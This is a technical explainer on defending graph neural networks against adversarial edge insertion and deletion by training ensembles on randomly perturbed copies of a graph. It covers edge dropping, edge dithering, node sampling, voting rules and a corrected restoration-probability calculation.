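# Ensembles of graph neural networks trained on randomly perturbed graphs: protection against edge attacks, computing cost and accuracy

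## Graph neural networks, edge attacks and training on altered copies

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. An attacker can therefore change the network's prediction for a node by adding or deleting a few edges, without altering the node's own features. One defence is to train a separate network on each of several randomly altered copies of the graph and combine the networks' predictions.

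*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a survey of twelve fields, describes GNNs as the default choice for data with relational structure and lists robustness among the constraints that determine whether people adopt them. In some of those fields, such as recommendation and fraud detection, people have a motive to cheat. *GNN-Ensemble* (Wei, Qiao and Jadav, 2023) gives the example of a merchant who links their own products to particular items so that a recommendation system shows those products more often.

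Most research on such attacks uses node classification, a task in which the network receives a single large graph and the correct classes of a few nodes, and predicts the classes of the others. In a citation graph, for instance, each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, the features record which words the paper contains, and the class is its research topic.

### One layer of a graph convolutional network

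The usual starting point is the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here H⁽ˡ⁾ holds one row of numbers per node, starting with the raw features. The matrix Ã records which nodes share an edge, with an extra link from every node to itself, and D̃ holds the number of links at each node. Training sets the weights W⁽ˡ⁾. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node i the same rule reads

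$$h_i^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\;h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\Big)$$

where j runs over node i and its neighbours, and d counts a node's links including the one to itself. So each node takes a weighted sum over its neighbourhood and passes the result through a learned transformation. Kipf and Welling's standard model has two such layers and then converts the output into class probabilities, which means that a prediction depends on everything within two edges of the node.

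They tested it on three citation graphs, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, which became the standard benchmarks. Training used only 20 labelled papers per class (140 in all for Cora), and the test set had 1,000 papers. In the table, the average number of edges per node is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, because each edge counts for two nodes. The last column is for a network that uses the features but not the edges.

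| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Edges per node | GCN accuracy | Accuracy without edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 4.0 | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 2.8 | 70.3% | 46.5% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.4% |

Using the edges raises accuracy by 26 percentage points on Cora but by fewer than eight on PubMed. A defence that discards edges could therefore reduce accuracy much more on Cora.

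Results are easy to confuse because the attack studies below used a different graph, Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, and sometimes call it Cora. They also used only the largest connected part of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges.

### What one inserted edge does

A Cora node has four edges on average. In one example, all four lead to papers on the node's own topic, and an attacker adds a fifth edge to a paper on another topic.

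The effect can be seen in a simplified example where the layer takes a plain average over the neighbours and each paper has a single feature between 0 and 1, which measures how well its vocabulary fits the topic. The classifier gets the node right when the average is above 0.5. If the four true neighbours have the values 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, their average is 0.60 and the prediction is correct. An inserted neighbour with the value 0 lowers the average to 2.40 / 5 = 0.48, which makes the prediction wrong.

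In general, if a node has m true neighbours with average value μ, inserting a neighbour with value x shifts the average by (x − μ)/(m + 1). In this example the shift is −0.12. With forty true neighbours it would be about −0.015, so a single inserted edge does the most harm to nodes with few neighbours.

With the real GCN weights, an inserted neighbour can have more weight than any genuine one. Suppose the attacked paper and its true neighbours each had four edges before the attack, so that each true neighbour's weight was 1/√(5·5) = 0.20. The inserted edge lowers this to 1/√(6·5) ≈ 0.18. If the inserted neighbour had one edge and now has two, its weight is 1/√(6·3) ≈ 0.24.

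### Kinds of attack, and how to measure them

A structure attack is a deliberate addition or deletion of edges meant to cause wrong predictions. It is an evasion attack if the attacker changes the graph after training, when the network makes its predictions, and a poisoning attack if the attacker changes the graph on which the network trains. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, write the poisoning attacker's problem as

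$$\max_{\tilde A\in\Phi(A)}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A,X),y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A,X),y\big)$$

In a poisoning attack, the attacker looks for an altered graph Ã, within the permitted set Φ(A), on which the network performs as badly as possible after training on it. In an evasion attack, the weights θ* come from training on the clean graph A and stay fixed. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change also changes the training. It is also the more natural threat on a citation graph, where the same graph is used for training and prediction.

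The permitted set comes from a budget Δ, the largest number of edges the attacker may change. For an attack on the whole graph, researchers usually state the budget as a share of the edges: 5% of Cora is 271 edges. For an attack on one node they tie it to the number of edges the node has. Two attacks recur throughout this literature:

- Nettack, from Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, aims at one chosen node and repeatedly makes whichever small change to edges or features most favours a wrong class, judged on a simplified GCN.
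- Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, poisons the graph as a whole by estimating how each possible edge change would affect the network's loss after training, then making the most harmful change and repeating.

Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack two more changes than the target node had edges, which would be six for the four-edge Cora node, and retrained the network after each attack. The share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. A single inserted edge is a mild attack by comparison. When Nettack could make changes only at five of the target's neighbours, and not at the target itself, the share still fell to 67%.

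Metattack spreads its changes across the graph, so its effect on average accuracy is smaller. With 5% of the edges changed, a GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, the same share of changes made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the graph. About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML were insertions, most of which linked papers of different classes. Zügner and Günnemann also noticed that the attack slightly favoured nodes with few edges.

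Two numbers then describe any defence. Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes it classifies correctly when nobody has attacked the graph. Accuracy under attack is the same share after a stated attack with a stated budget, and it means little unless one also knows whether the attacker took the defence into account. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is an adaptive attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks give a proper test, because any attack yields just an upper bound on robustness and a weak attack yields a loose one. (Lower bounds come from certificates, which are proofs that no attack within the budget can change a prediction.)

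### The defence in five steps

In outline, the defence works like this:

1. Take the graph as it is, whether or not someone has attacked it.
2. Draw k perturbed copies, each with some edges or nodes changed at random.
3. Train one network, the base network, on each copy.
4. Let every base network predict the class of each node.
5. Combine the k predictions into one, by a vote or by averaging probabilities.

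Wei and colleagues built a system of this kind. In their main setting, k is 100, and each base network trains on a random 70% of the nodes and half of the features.

Under poisoning, the defender has only the attacked graph to copy in the first step, so every base network trains on a randomly altered version of it. *Edge Dithering for Robust Adaptive Graph Convolutional Networks* (Ioannidis and Giannakis, 2019), which flips edges at random to try to undo an attack, explicitly draws its copies from the already perturbed graph. *Tensor Graph Convolutional Networks for Multi-relational and Robust Learning* (2020) also describes the starting graph as "potentially compromised". Under evasion, the training copies are clean and the false edges arrive at step 4, where protection depends largely on whether the networks process the attacked graph itself or altered copies of it.

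The defender sees five edges at the Cora node and does not know which one is false. If each copy keeps or drops each edge at random, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible neighbourhoods. Half of them lack the false edge, but only one is the true neighbourhood. If every edge has the same chance of surviving, random deletion removes true and false edges at the same rate. Among copies that keep at least one edge, the expected neighbour average is therefore exactly 0.48, the attacked value, so averaging the copies' neighbour averages does not undo the attack.

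Any benefit must come from the steps between the neighbour average and the final answer. In the toy example, a copy gives the wrong class if it contains the false edge, and the right class if it lacks that edge but keeps at least one true edge. Among copies with any edges left, a majority vote therefore succeeds only if more than half lack the false edge. A trained network is less brittle than a single threshold because it uses many features and its weights are fitted to the whole graph, but the same difficulty remains.

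GNNs tolerate random changes far better than chosen ones, which gives some hope for the defence. When Zügner and colleagues replaced Nettack with random insertions of edges to nodes of other classes, the GCN still classified 61% of the targets correctly, against 1% under Nettack. On Cora-ML, 5% of random changes raised the error rate only from 16.6% to 18.0%, even though these changes deleted edges only within classes and inserted them only between classes. A defender's random changes lack this bias, so each changed edge should reduce accuracy even less. The defence assumes that random changes disrupt the attacker's careful selection more than they disrupt the ordinary signal in the graph.

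### Three methods that are easy to confuse

Several methods use randomly altered copies of a graph, and authors call more than one of them an "ensemble". The methods differ in how many networks they train and when they use the copies.

The defence outlined above trains k networks, each with its own weights and its own altered copy of the graph. Each copy stays the same throughout training.

*DropEdge* (2019) trains one network on changing copies of the graph, deleting a new random set of edges at every pass through the training data and none during validation and testing. This produces a single set of weights and a single prediction on the unaltered graph, so there are no votes to combine as in an ensemble. Rong, Huang and colleagues designed it to reduce overfitting and make deep networks trainable, not to defend against attacks. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025), which re-examines the method,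 reports that DropEdge unexpectedly fails to improve robustness.

Randomized smoothing runs one trained network on many randomly perturbed copies of the input at prediction time. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, 2020) define the smoothed prediction as the class the network is most likely to output for a randomly perturbed input, and they estimate it by sampling. They call the result an ensemble, although all the votes come from one trained network. Their guarantees cover evasion attacks, which change the input after the network has been trained.

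Some methods fall between these two approaches. Ioannidis and Giannakis feed all their altered copies of the graph into one network, which learns how much weight to give each. *Scalable Consistency Training for Graph Neural Networks via Self-Ensemble Self-Distillation* (2021) trains a single network to make consistent predictions for a node across many random versions of its neighbourhood, and contrasts this with ensembles of several models.

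The differences matter most under poisoning. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to change 25% of the edges of Cora-ML, then swapped weights between the clean and the poisoned graph. Weights from the clean graph lost very little accuracy on the poisoned one, while weights from the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one, which shows that Metattack did its damage during training. Sampling many copies at prediction time leaves such weights unchanged, whereas training on altered copies could at least lead the base networks to learn different ones. A good result for randomized smoothing against evasion is therefore weak evidence about how an ensemble of k networks would perform on a poisoned graph, and vice versa.

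## Choosing how to alter each copy of the graph

A defender can alter a copy in four ways: delete edges, insert edges, remove some nodes along with their edges, or keep the nodes and edges but blank out some nodes' features. Which of these helps depends on what the attacker did, and attackers mostly insert edges. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared several attacks, including Nettack, and found that they favoured inserting edges over deleting them and tended to link the target to nodes with different features and labels. Changing features alone generally failed to change the prediction.

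In one of their examples, a paper in Cora-ML had three edges. Nettack deleted the edge to a paper with a similar vocabulary and inserted edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. The defender sees four edges, two of them false, and has no sign that a true edge is missing. To restore this neighbourhood exactly, a copy would have to drop the two false edges, keep the two true ones and add back the deleted one.

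### Deleting edges

In the simplest scheme, each copy keeps each edge independently with probability p_keep. Every edge, true or false, is missing from a copy with probability 1 − p_keep. With p_keep = 0.9, a copy of Cora loses about 543 of its 5,429 edges. A node with d edges loses all of them with probability (1 − p_keep)^d. At p_keep = 0.5, this probability is 6% for a node with four edges and 50% for a node with one.

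Deleting edges cannot restore one that the attacker removed. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) in effect tested this case in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Their attacker could delete a single edge within two steps of the target, and their defence dropped random edges while training one network. On Cora, a gradient-based attack lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 71.3% without the defence and from 81.7% to 72.5% with it, so the defence barely weakened the attack. The small gain presumably arose because the network learned to cope with missing edges, since the defence restored none.

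*GraphDefense* (2019) describes edge dropping as a way to gain some robustness with little computation. As the number of modified edges grew, accuracy fell more with edge dropping than with the paper's own method, a form of adversarial training (training on deliberately attacked graphs). Both studies trained a single network on changing copies of the graph, so their results are evidence about edge deletion as a perturbation, not about ensembles.

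Random deletion is also used to protect privacy. *Beyond Homophily* (2026) applies it to discourage a GNN from memorising individual training edges, since memorised edges could reveal private links.

Uniform deletion ignores a useful clue, which is that false edges tend to join dissimilar nodes. Wu and colleagues used the clue directly and removed every edge between very dissimilar nodes before training. Chen, Li and Wu, in *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks via Dropping Graph Connections*, kept the randomness but biased it. They made the chance of keeping an edge between nodes i and j proportional to

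$$\frac{d_i\,d_j}{d_i+d_j}\;S_{ij}$$

where d is a node's number of edges and S is the similarity of the two nodes' features. An edge with zero similarity never survives.

The attacked Cora node from the previous section now has five edges. Its true neighbours have four each and the inserted neighbour has two. The degree factor is 20/9 ≈ 2.2 for a true edge and 10/7 ≈ 1.4 for the false one, so the false edge is less likely to survive even before similarity lowers its chances further.

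Chen and colleagues trained one network on such samples and averaged its predictions over further samples. This method beat an undefended GCN by 1.9 to 6.9 percentage points on Cora under Nettack, depending on the number of changes. Leaving similarity out of the formula reduced accuracy by 2.7 points on average. On the clean graph, the biased scheme scored 80.5%, against 81.5% for the GCN and 82.8% for uniform DropEdge, because some true edges also join papers with few words in common. The scheme also works only when the features are informative, and an attacker who knows the rule can get around it by picking well-connected nodes with similar vocabulary.

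More recently, Jia, Ma and Deng (2026) chose which edges to remove without using randomness. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* scores each edge by its effect on a complexity measure that appears in an upper bound on the network's test error. It then prunes the edges with the highest scores, among which false edges are over-represented. This produces only one graph, so it doesn't give an ensemble any variety, but a defender could prune first and then make randomly perturbed copies of the pruned graph.

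### Inserting edges

Insertion is the only one of the four that can restore an edge the attacker deleted. If it adds each absent edge to a copy with probability p_add, it restores any given deleted edge with that same probability, but it also adds many edges that never existed.

Even a small p_add adds many edges, because absent edges vastly outnumber present ones. Cora has about 3.66 million unlinked pairs of nodes. With p_add = 0.001, a copy gains about 3,660 random edges, two thirds as many as the original graph had, or 2.7 random neighbours per node. On PubMed, which has seven times as many nodes, the same p_add gives each node about 20 random neighbours, compared with an average of 4.5 real ones.

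Most of these randomly inserted edges join papers on different topics, as an attacker's insertions do. Each random insertion does much less harm than an attacker's. In Zügner and Günnemann's test, a GCN on Cora-ML tolerated 5% random changes fairly well, but that is a small amount compared with the number of insertions here. Insertion keeps the true edges but dilutes them, because every extra neighbour lowers the weight of the others.

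### Sampling nodes with their edges

A copy can instead contain a random subset of the nodes and the edges between them. An edge stays only if both of its endpoints are sampled, so sampling 70% of the nodes keeps each edge with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A copy of Cora would then have about 1,900 nodes and 2,660 edges.

If a node is in the copy, each of its neighbours is present with probability 0.7. The four-edge Cora node with one inserted edge therefore loses the false neighbour in 30% of the copies that include the node, and keeps 2.8 of its four true neighbours on average. Like edge deletion, leaving out nodes can remove inserted edges but cannot restore deleted ones. However, it removes all of a node's edges together. If an attacker has linked one node to many targets, leaving out that node removes all of those false edges, but leaving out a well-connected node that the attacker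 has not used removes many true ones.

Sampling can also remove labels. If labelled nodes are as likely to be dropped as any others, a 70% sample of Cora keeps about 98 of the 140 labelled papers, or 14 per class instead of 20.

The number of edges falls quickly as the sample shrinks. A copy containing 30% of the nodes keeps each edge with probability 0.09, and in Cora the nodes in such a copy have 1.2 neighbours on average, down from 4.0.

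When a method combines perturbations, an edge's chances of surviving each one multiply. *RF-GNN* (2023), a detector of automated accounts on social networks, samples nodes, then features, and then drops edges among the remaining nodes. If it kept 70% of the nodes and each remaining edge with probability 0.9, for example, an edge would survive with probability of about 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44, because both its endpoints must remain. Comparing such a method with plain edge deletion requires this combined figure.

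### Silencing a node's features

The last option keeps every node and edge but sets all the features of some nodes to zero. *Graph Random Neural Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls this DropNode, but *Graph Convolutional Neural Networks with Node Transition Probability-based Message Passing* (2020) uses the same name for removing nodes from the graph during training.

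Feng and colleagues set all of a node's features to zero with probability δ and multiply the remaining nodes' features by 1/(1 − δ), which keeps the expected input unchanged. They then spread the features over the graph by averaging the results of 0 to K propagation steps. Setting node i's features to zero is equivalent to deleting column i of the combined propagation matrix, so no other node receives i's features by any route.

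This removes an inserted neighbour's own words, but it leaves two of the false edge's effects in place:

- The edge still counts towards the target's number of links. In the previous section's example, an inserted edge lowered each true neighbour's weight from 0.20 to 0.18. Deleting the edge brings the weight back to 0.20, while silencing the neighbour leaves it at 0.18.
- The silenced node still passes on what it receives. If the attacker linked the target to a paper in a cluster on another topic, the rest of that cluster still reaches the target in two steps.

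*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Ensemble Learning* (2022) presents an ensemble called GEL, which reduces this relaying by silencing nodes again at every propagation step. GEL also gives each base network a different silencing probability, generally highest for the first and lowest for the last, so that the networks differ more.

Silencing a paper discards its words, which are true information, and the silenced papers sometimes include the target itself. Feng and colleagues expect similar neighbours to make up for this loss, but warn that their method may fail on graphs where linked nodes tend to differ. On unattacked citation graphs, silencing did slightly better than the alternatives within their system. It scored 85.4% on Cora, against 84.5% for deleting edges, and 82.7% against 80.9% on PubMed. Both their method and GEL use every node's full features at prediction time. If an attacker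 inserts edges after training, the networks therefore still use the false neighbours' features, though they have learned to depend less on any one neighbour.

### Edge dithering

Ioannidis and Giannakis combine deletion and insertion in a scheme they call edge dithering. The name comes from audio and image processing, where engineers add noise on purpose to turn a systematic rounding error into a random one. Each copy follows one rule for every pair of nodes:

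$$\Pr(\text{the copy has the edge})=\begin{cases}p_{\text{keep}} & \text{if the given graph has it}\\[2pt] p_{\text{add}} & \text{if the given graph lacks it}\end{cases}$$

In their paper, q₁ is p_keep and q₂ is the probability that an absent edge stays absent, so p_add = 1 − q₂. The caption of their sensitivity plot labels q₁ the edge creation probability and q₂ the edge deletion probability, which contradicts the rule and could mislead someone implementing it.

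The experiments with Nettack used ten randomly drawn copies with q₁ = 0.9 and q₂ = 0.999, or p_keep = 0.9 and p_add = 0.001. The experiments with random insertions used p_add = 0 because the attack was known to have deleted no edges.

They argue for the scheme by asking how likely some copy is to undo the attack. For a single edge the answer is simple. An inserted edge is present in all k copies with probability p_keep^k, so it is missing from at least one with probability

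$$1-p_{\text{keep}}^{\,k}=1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

A deleted edge returns in at least one copy with probability

$$1-(1-p_{\text{add}})^{k}=1-0.999^{10}\approx 1\%$$

With the published settings, edge dithering has a fair chance of removing any given false edge from at least one copy of the graph, but almost no chance of restoring a deleted edge.

### The chance of restoring a whole neighbourhood

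Ioannidis and Giannakis also claim that, with high probability, at least one copy restores a node's entire original neighbourhood. This is true in the limit of very many copies, but the proof in their appendix gives the wrong probability for any particular number of copies.

The proof sorts the possible edges at a node into four groups. Let a be the number of true edges still present, b the number of inserted edges, c the number of deleted edges and e the number of pairs that are rightly unlinked. In the notation used here, the appendix gives the probability of restoration as

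$$\left(1-(1-p_{\text{keep}})^k\right)^{a}\left(1-p_{\text{keep}}^{\,k}\right)^{b}\left(1-(1-p_{\text{add}})^k\right)^{c}\left(1-p_{\text{add}}^{\,k}\right)^{e}$$

Each factor is the chance that one edge has its original state in at least one copy. The product is therefore the chance that every edge has its original state in at least one copy, but that copy may differ from edge to edge. For example, suppose one copy has dropped the false edge and a true one, and a second copy has kept every edge. Each edge then has its original state in at least one of the two copies, but neither copy has the original neighbourhood.

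For one copy to restore everything, all the edges must come out right in the same draw. The chance of this in a single copy, and then in at least one of k copies, is

$$r=p_{\text{keep}}^{\,a}\,(1-p_{\text{keep}})^{b}\,p_{\text{add}}^{\,c}\,(1-p_{\text{add}})^{e},\qquad P=1-(1-r)^k$$

The Cora node with four true edges and one inserted edge has a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0. The graph has 2,708 nodes, so e = 2,708 − 1 − 5 = 2,702. With ten copies and the published settings, the appendix's product has three factors that are almost exactly 1, and what remains is the 65% for the single inserted edge. The correct calculation is

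$$r=0.9^4\times 0.1\times 0.999^{2702}\approx 0.656\times 0.1\times 0.067\approx 0.0044$$

$$P=1-(1-0.0044)^{10}\approx 4\%$$

The factor 0.067 is the chance that the node gains no random neighbours, and it lowers the result more than the loss of true edges does.

The gap matters most when choosing k. For a 95% chance of full restoration for this node, the correct formula gives 681 copies, while the product gives only 29.

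When the attacker has also deleted an edge, restoration is very unlikely. For Wu and colleagues' example node, with two true edges left, two inserted and one deleted, the product gives a 0.4% chance for ten copies, but the correct figure is about one in 200,000. Setting p_keep to 0.5 and p_add to 1/2,805 maximises the chance for that node, but raises it only to about one in 12,000.

A defence does not need full restoration, because a copy that has lost the false edge and one of the four true ones will usually still lead to the right class. If p_add is zero, the chance that at least one of ten copies lacks the false edge and keeps at least one true edge is also about 65%, so for the example node the appendix's number also holds for this looser, more useful condition. The defence must then give that copy enough influence over the final prediction.

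### Setting p_keep and p_add

There is little direct evidence on these settings. Ioannidis and Giannakis varied p_keep, p_add and the number of copies on Cora with 30 attacked nodes. They report that accuracy was "relative smooth for certain ranges of the parameters" and rose significantly even with few copies. With 30 nodes, a single changed prediction moves the accuracy of one run by 3.3 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish between settings of similar quality. They argue that the gain from few copies supports their restoration claim, but at their own settings ten copies restore the example node's neighbourhood only 4% of the time. The benefit more likely comes from partial repairs or from other features of their network, which beat a GCN even on unattacked graphs.

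The 2020 successor, *Tensor Graph Convolutional Networks for Multi-relational and Robust Learning*, leaves the matter unresolved. It uses the same sampling rule and settings, and repeats the sensitivity test with the same conclusion. It replaces the faulty product with the chance that no copy repairs a given edge, which is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% for an inserted edge and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% for a deleted one. For whole neighbourhoods, it refers only to "a similar argument" and gives no rate.

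The choice therefore rests mainly on calculation. The table shows the results of the corrected formula for the Cora node with four true edges and one inserted edge.

| p_keep | p_add | True neighbours kept | Random neighbours added | Full restoration in one copy | In at least one of ten | Copies needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 4% | 681 |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 40% | 59 |
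| 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 6.6% | 49% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 8.2% | 57% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 3.1% | 27% | 95 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5% | 14% | 194 |

Zero is a sensible default for p_add because attackers more often insert edges than delete them, and random insertion adds noise and computation without defending against this. Bahi points out that a real attacker may not be able to change arbitrary edges, and in many systems people can create their own links but cannot delete other people's.

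If deletions are a real threat, the defender should choose p_add by the number of random neighbours it adds to each node, which is roughly p_add times the number of nodes. A value that suits Cora is seven times too large for PubMed. It would probably be better to insert edges only between similar nodes, because those are the edges that attackers tend to delete. If each node had ten plausible partners and each copy linked it to each of them with probability 0.1, each node would gain about one neighbour per copy. A deleted edge to one of those partners would then return in at least one of ten copies 65% of the time, compared with 1% under the published setting. This approach is an extrapolation from Wu and colleagues' findings, and they did not test it.

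The best p_keep depends on how the defence combines the copies. If it can identify the good copies and give them more weight, as edge dithering's learned weights are meant to do, it needs only a few of them. The chance of full restoration is then highest when p_keep = a/(a + b), the fraction of the edges the defender sees that are genuine. This is 0.8 for the example node. It falls to 0.4 if Nettack uses its full budget of six insertions on a four-edge node, and the chance that at least one of ten copies fully restores the neighbourhood is then only about 1%. The defender does not know b, which varies from node to node, so no single p_keep is right for the whole graph.

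An equal vote needs a p_keep well below 0.9, because at 0.9 only one copy in ten lacks the false edge and the other nine outvote it. In the toy model of the previous section, where any copy with the false edge gives the wrong class, correct copies outnumber wrong ones only if p_keep is below about 0.48. A p_keep of 0.4 meets this condition, but the node then keeps an average of 1.6 of its four true neighbours and has no neighbours at all in 8% of the copies. A trained network does not fail as abruptly as the toy model, so the threshold for a real ensemble may be higher. A defender planning to use a vote should therefore compare values from about 0.4 upwards on both the clean graph and an attacked one, without assuming that 0.9 carries over from edge dithering.

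## Training the networks and combining their predictions

A defender can train a separate network on each copy, either independently or with the networks influencing one another during training. Alternatively, the defender can use a single network and either feed it all the copies or train it on a new copy at every step. These methods differ in how they handle a false edge that remains in some copies but not in others.

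### Independent networks

Wei and colleagues modelled their system, GNN-Ensemble, on the random forest, an older method that trains many decision trees on random parts of a dataset and lets them vote. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random 70% of the nodes and keep the edges between them.
2. Draw a random half of the features, which for Cora means about 716 of 1,433.
3. Train one GNN on this sample, using the labelled nodes it contains.
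4. Repeat with new draws until there are 100 networks.
5. For each test node, average the networks' class probabilities and choose the class with the highest average.

In symbols, if network j gives node x the probability p_j(c | x) of belonging to class c, the ensemble predicts

$$\hat y(x)=\arg\max_c\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(c\mid x)$$

Each network is trained independently of the others, because averaging cancels errors only if the networks make different ones. Wei and colleagues concede, however, that the errors in a large pool will never be completely uncorrelated. Independent networks can also train in parallel, and a defender can add more later without retraining the rest.

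The base network in these experiments was usually GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own representation separate from the summary of its neighbours. An inserted edge therefore dilutes the information from the true neighbours but not the node's own features.

The 70% sampling rate weakens the defence. If each network predicts from its own copy, a given false neighbour is present in 70% of the copies that include the attacked node, so the vote in the toy example fails. Sampling fewer than half of the nodes would leave the false neighbour in a minority of those copies, but Wei and colleagues found that 30% samples lose too much of the graph.

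### Voting rules

Wei and colleagues describe three ways to combine the predictions:

- In hard voting, each network votes for its most probable class and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the higher average confidence wins.
- In soft voting, the ensemble averages the probabilities, as in the formula above.
- In weighted voting, some networks count for more. The weights can reflect each network's past accuracy (for hard votes) or its confidence in the prediction at hand (for soft votes).

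They found that no voting rule was consistently best. Hard and soft voting differed by only about 0.2 percentage points, or two of Cora's 1,000 test papers, so they reported results for soft voting alone. They do not say whether they compared the rules on attacked graphs, where the two can produce opposite answers.

Suppose there are two classes and ten networks. Six networks have lost the false edge and give the right class a probability of 0.55, while the other four still have the edge and give it 0.05. Hard voting picks the right class by six votes to four, but soft voting picks the wrong one because the average probability of the right class is only 0.35. Now suppose that only four networks have lost the edge and give the right class a probability of 0.95, while the six that still have the edge give it 0.45. Hard voting picks the wrong class by six votes to four, but soft voting picks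 the right one, with an average probability of 0.65.

An attack like Nettack, which picks the changes that most favour a wrong class, probably produces confident errors. Heavy random edge deletion leaves nodes with few neighbours, so predictions are less certain even on the copies the attack didn't damage. Both effects favour hard voting over averaging the networks' probabilities, but a defender can easily compute both from the same trained networks and should compare them under attack.

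Weighting networks by accuracy helps little against an attack on a single node, because one can't tell from a network's overall accuracy whether its copy of the graph lacks the false edge at that node. The accuracy estimates are also noisy. The standard Cora split has 500 validation papers (labelled papers kept out of training to compare models), so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Weighting by confidence gives extra influence to networks that are confidently wrong.

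### Linked networks

The method GEL, from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Ensemble Learning*, links its networks through the loss. Its premise is that networks trained without any interaction may learn similar representations and so fall for the same perturbation. Each base network spreads the node features over the graph and then classifies the result with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that does not itself use the edges. One round of training goes like this:

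1. For each network, silence random nodes, using that network's own silencing probability.
2. Spread the remaining features over the graph, silencing nodes again at each step, and compute the class probabilities.
3. Add up the classification errors on the labelled nodes and a penalty for disagreement between consecutive networks.
4. Update all the networks' weights together.

The rounds continue until the loss stops improving. GEL used six networks on Cora, with silencing probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, and only two on PubMed, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Each network gets a new random set of silenced nodes in every round, unlike GNN-Ensemble's networks, which each train on a fixed copy of the graph.

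If Z_v^(i) is the vector of class probabilities that network i gives node v, the loss for k networks is

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{v\ \text{labelled}}\log Z^{(i)}_{v,\,y_v}\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=2}^{k}\ \sum_{v=1}^{n}\big\|Z^{(i)}_v-Z^{(i-1)}_v\big\|_2^2$$

where y_v is the correct class and n is the number of nodes. The setting λ, which was 1.0 on Cora and PubMed and 0.7 on Citeseer, controls the strength of the link. The penalty covers all 2,708 nodes of Cora, not just the 140 labelled ones, so unlabelled nodes also help to train the networks.

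The paper describes this as passing knowledge from each network to the next, so that a later network can avoid an earlier one's mistakes. But the penalty only pulls neighbouring networks in the chain together, whether their predictions are right or wrong. Because the algorithm updates all the weights at once, the penalty also pulls earlier networks towards later ones, unless the builder holds the earlier predictions fixed while computing it.

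For example, suppose there are only two classes, and three networks give an unlabelled target probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 of belonging to the wrong one. A hard vote classifies the node correctly by two to one. If the penalty acted directly on these probabilities, they would converge on their average, 0.57, and all three networks would be wrong. If all three probabilities had been lower, at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, they would converge on 0.27 and all three networks would be right. The penalty therefore has much the same effect as soft voting, but it acts during training and removes some of the disagreement that a later vote could have used.

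GEL also has a parallel variant where the earlier networks train independently and only the last one learns from their predictions. It was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the chain on unattacked Cora and equally accurate on PubMed. This is some evidence that linking the networks raises accuracy on unattacked graphs, but the comparison doesn't test whether linked networks resist a deliberate attack better than independent ones.

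The published algorithm ends with a classifier's output and has no voting or averaging step, so anyone implementing it must decide whether to use the last network's prediction or combine all of them. It also doesn't specify any rescaling to compensate for silenced features, which Feng and colleagues include in their version. Without rescaling, a network trained with a silencing probability of 0.7 would receive inputs at prediction time more than three times as large as its average inputs in training.

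### One network that reads all the copies

A defender can also let training decide how much each source of information should count. The simplest case has two sources. Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, combined a GNN with an MLP that uses only the node features, which no structure attack can alter:

$$\hat y=\beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}}+(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{MLP}},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\beta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\hat y}\,\big(\hat y_{\text{GNN}}-\hat y_{\text{MLP}}\big)$$

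Training adjusts β along with the networks' weights. The derivative shows that a node affects β only if the two networks' predictions for it differ. The node must also have a label, since unlabeled nodes do not enter the loss. In most of the experiments, β changed in visibly different ways during training on clean and attacked graphs, so it can also serve as a warning of an attack.

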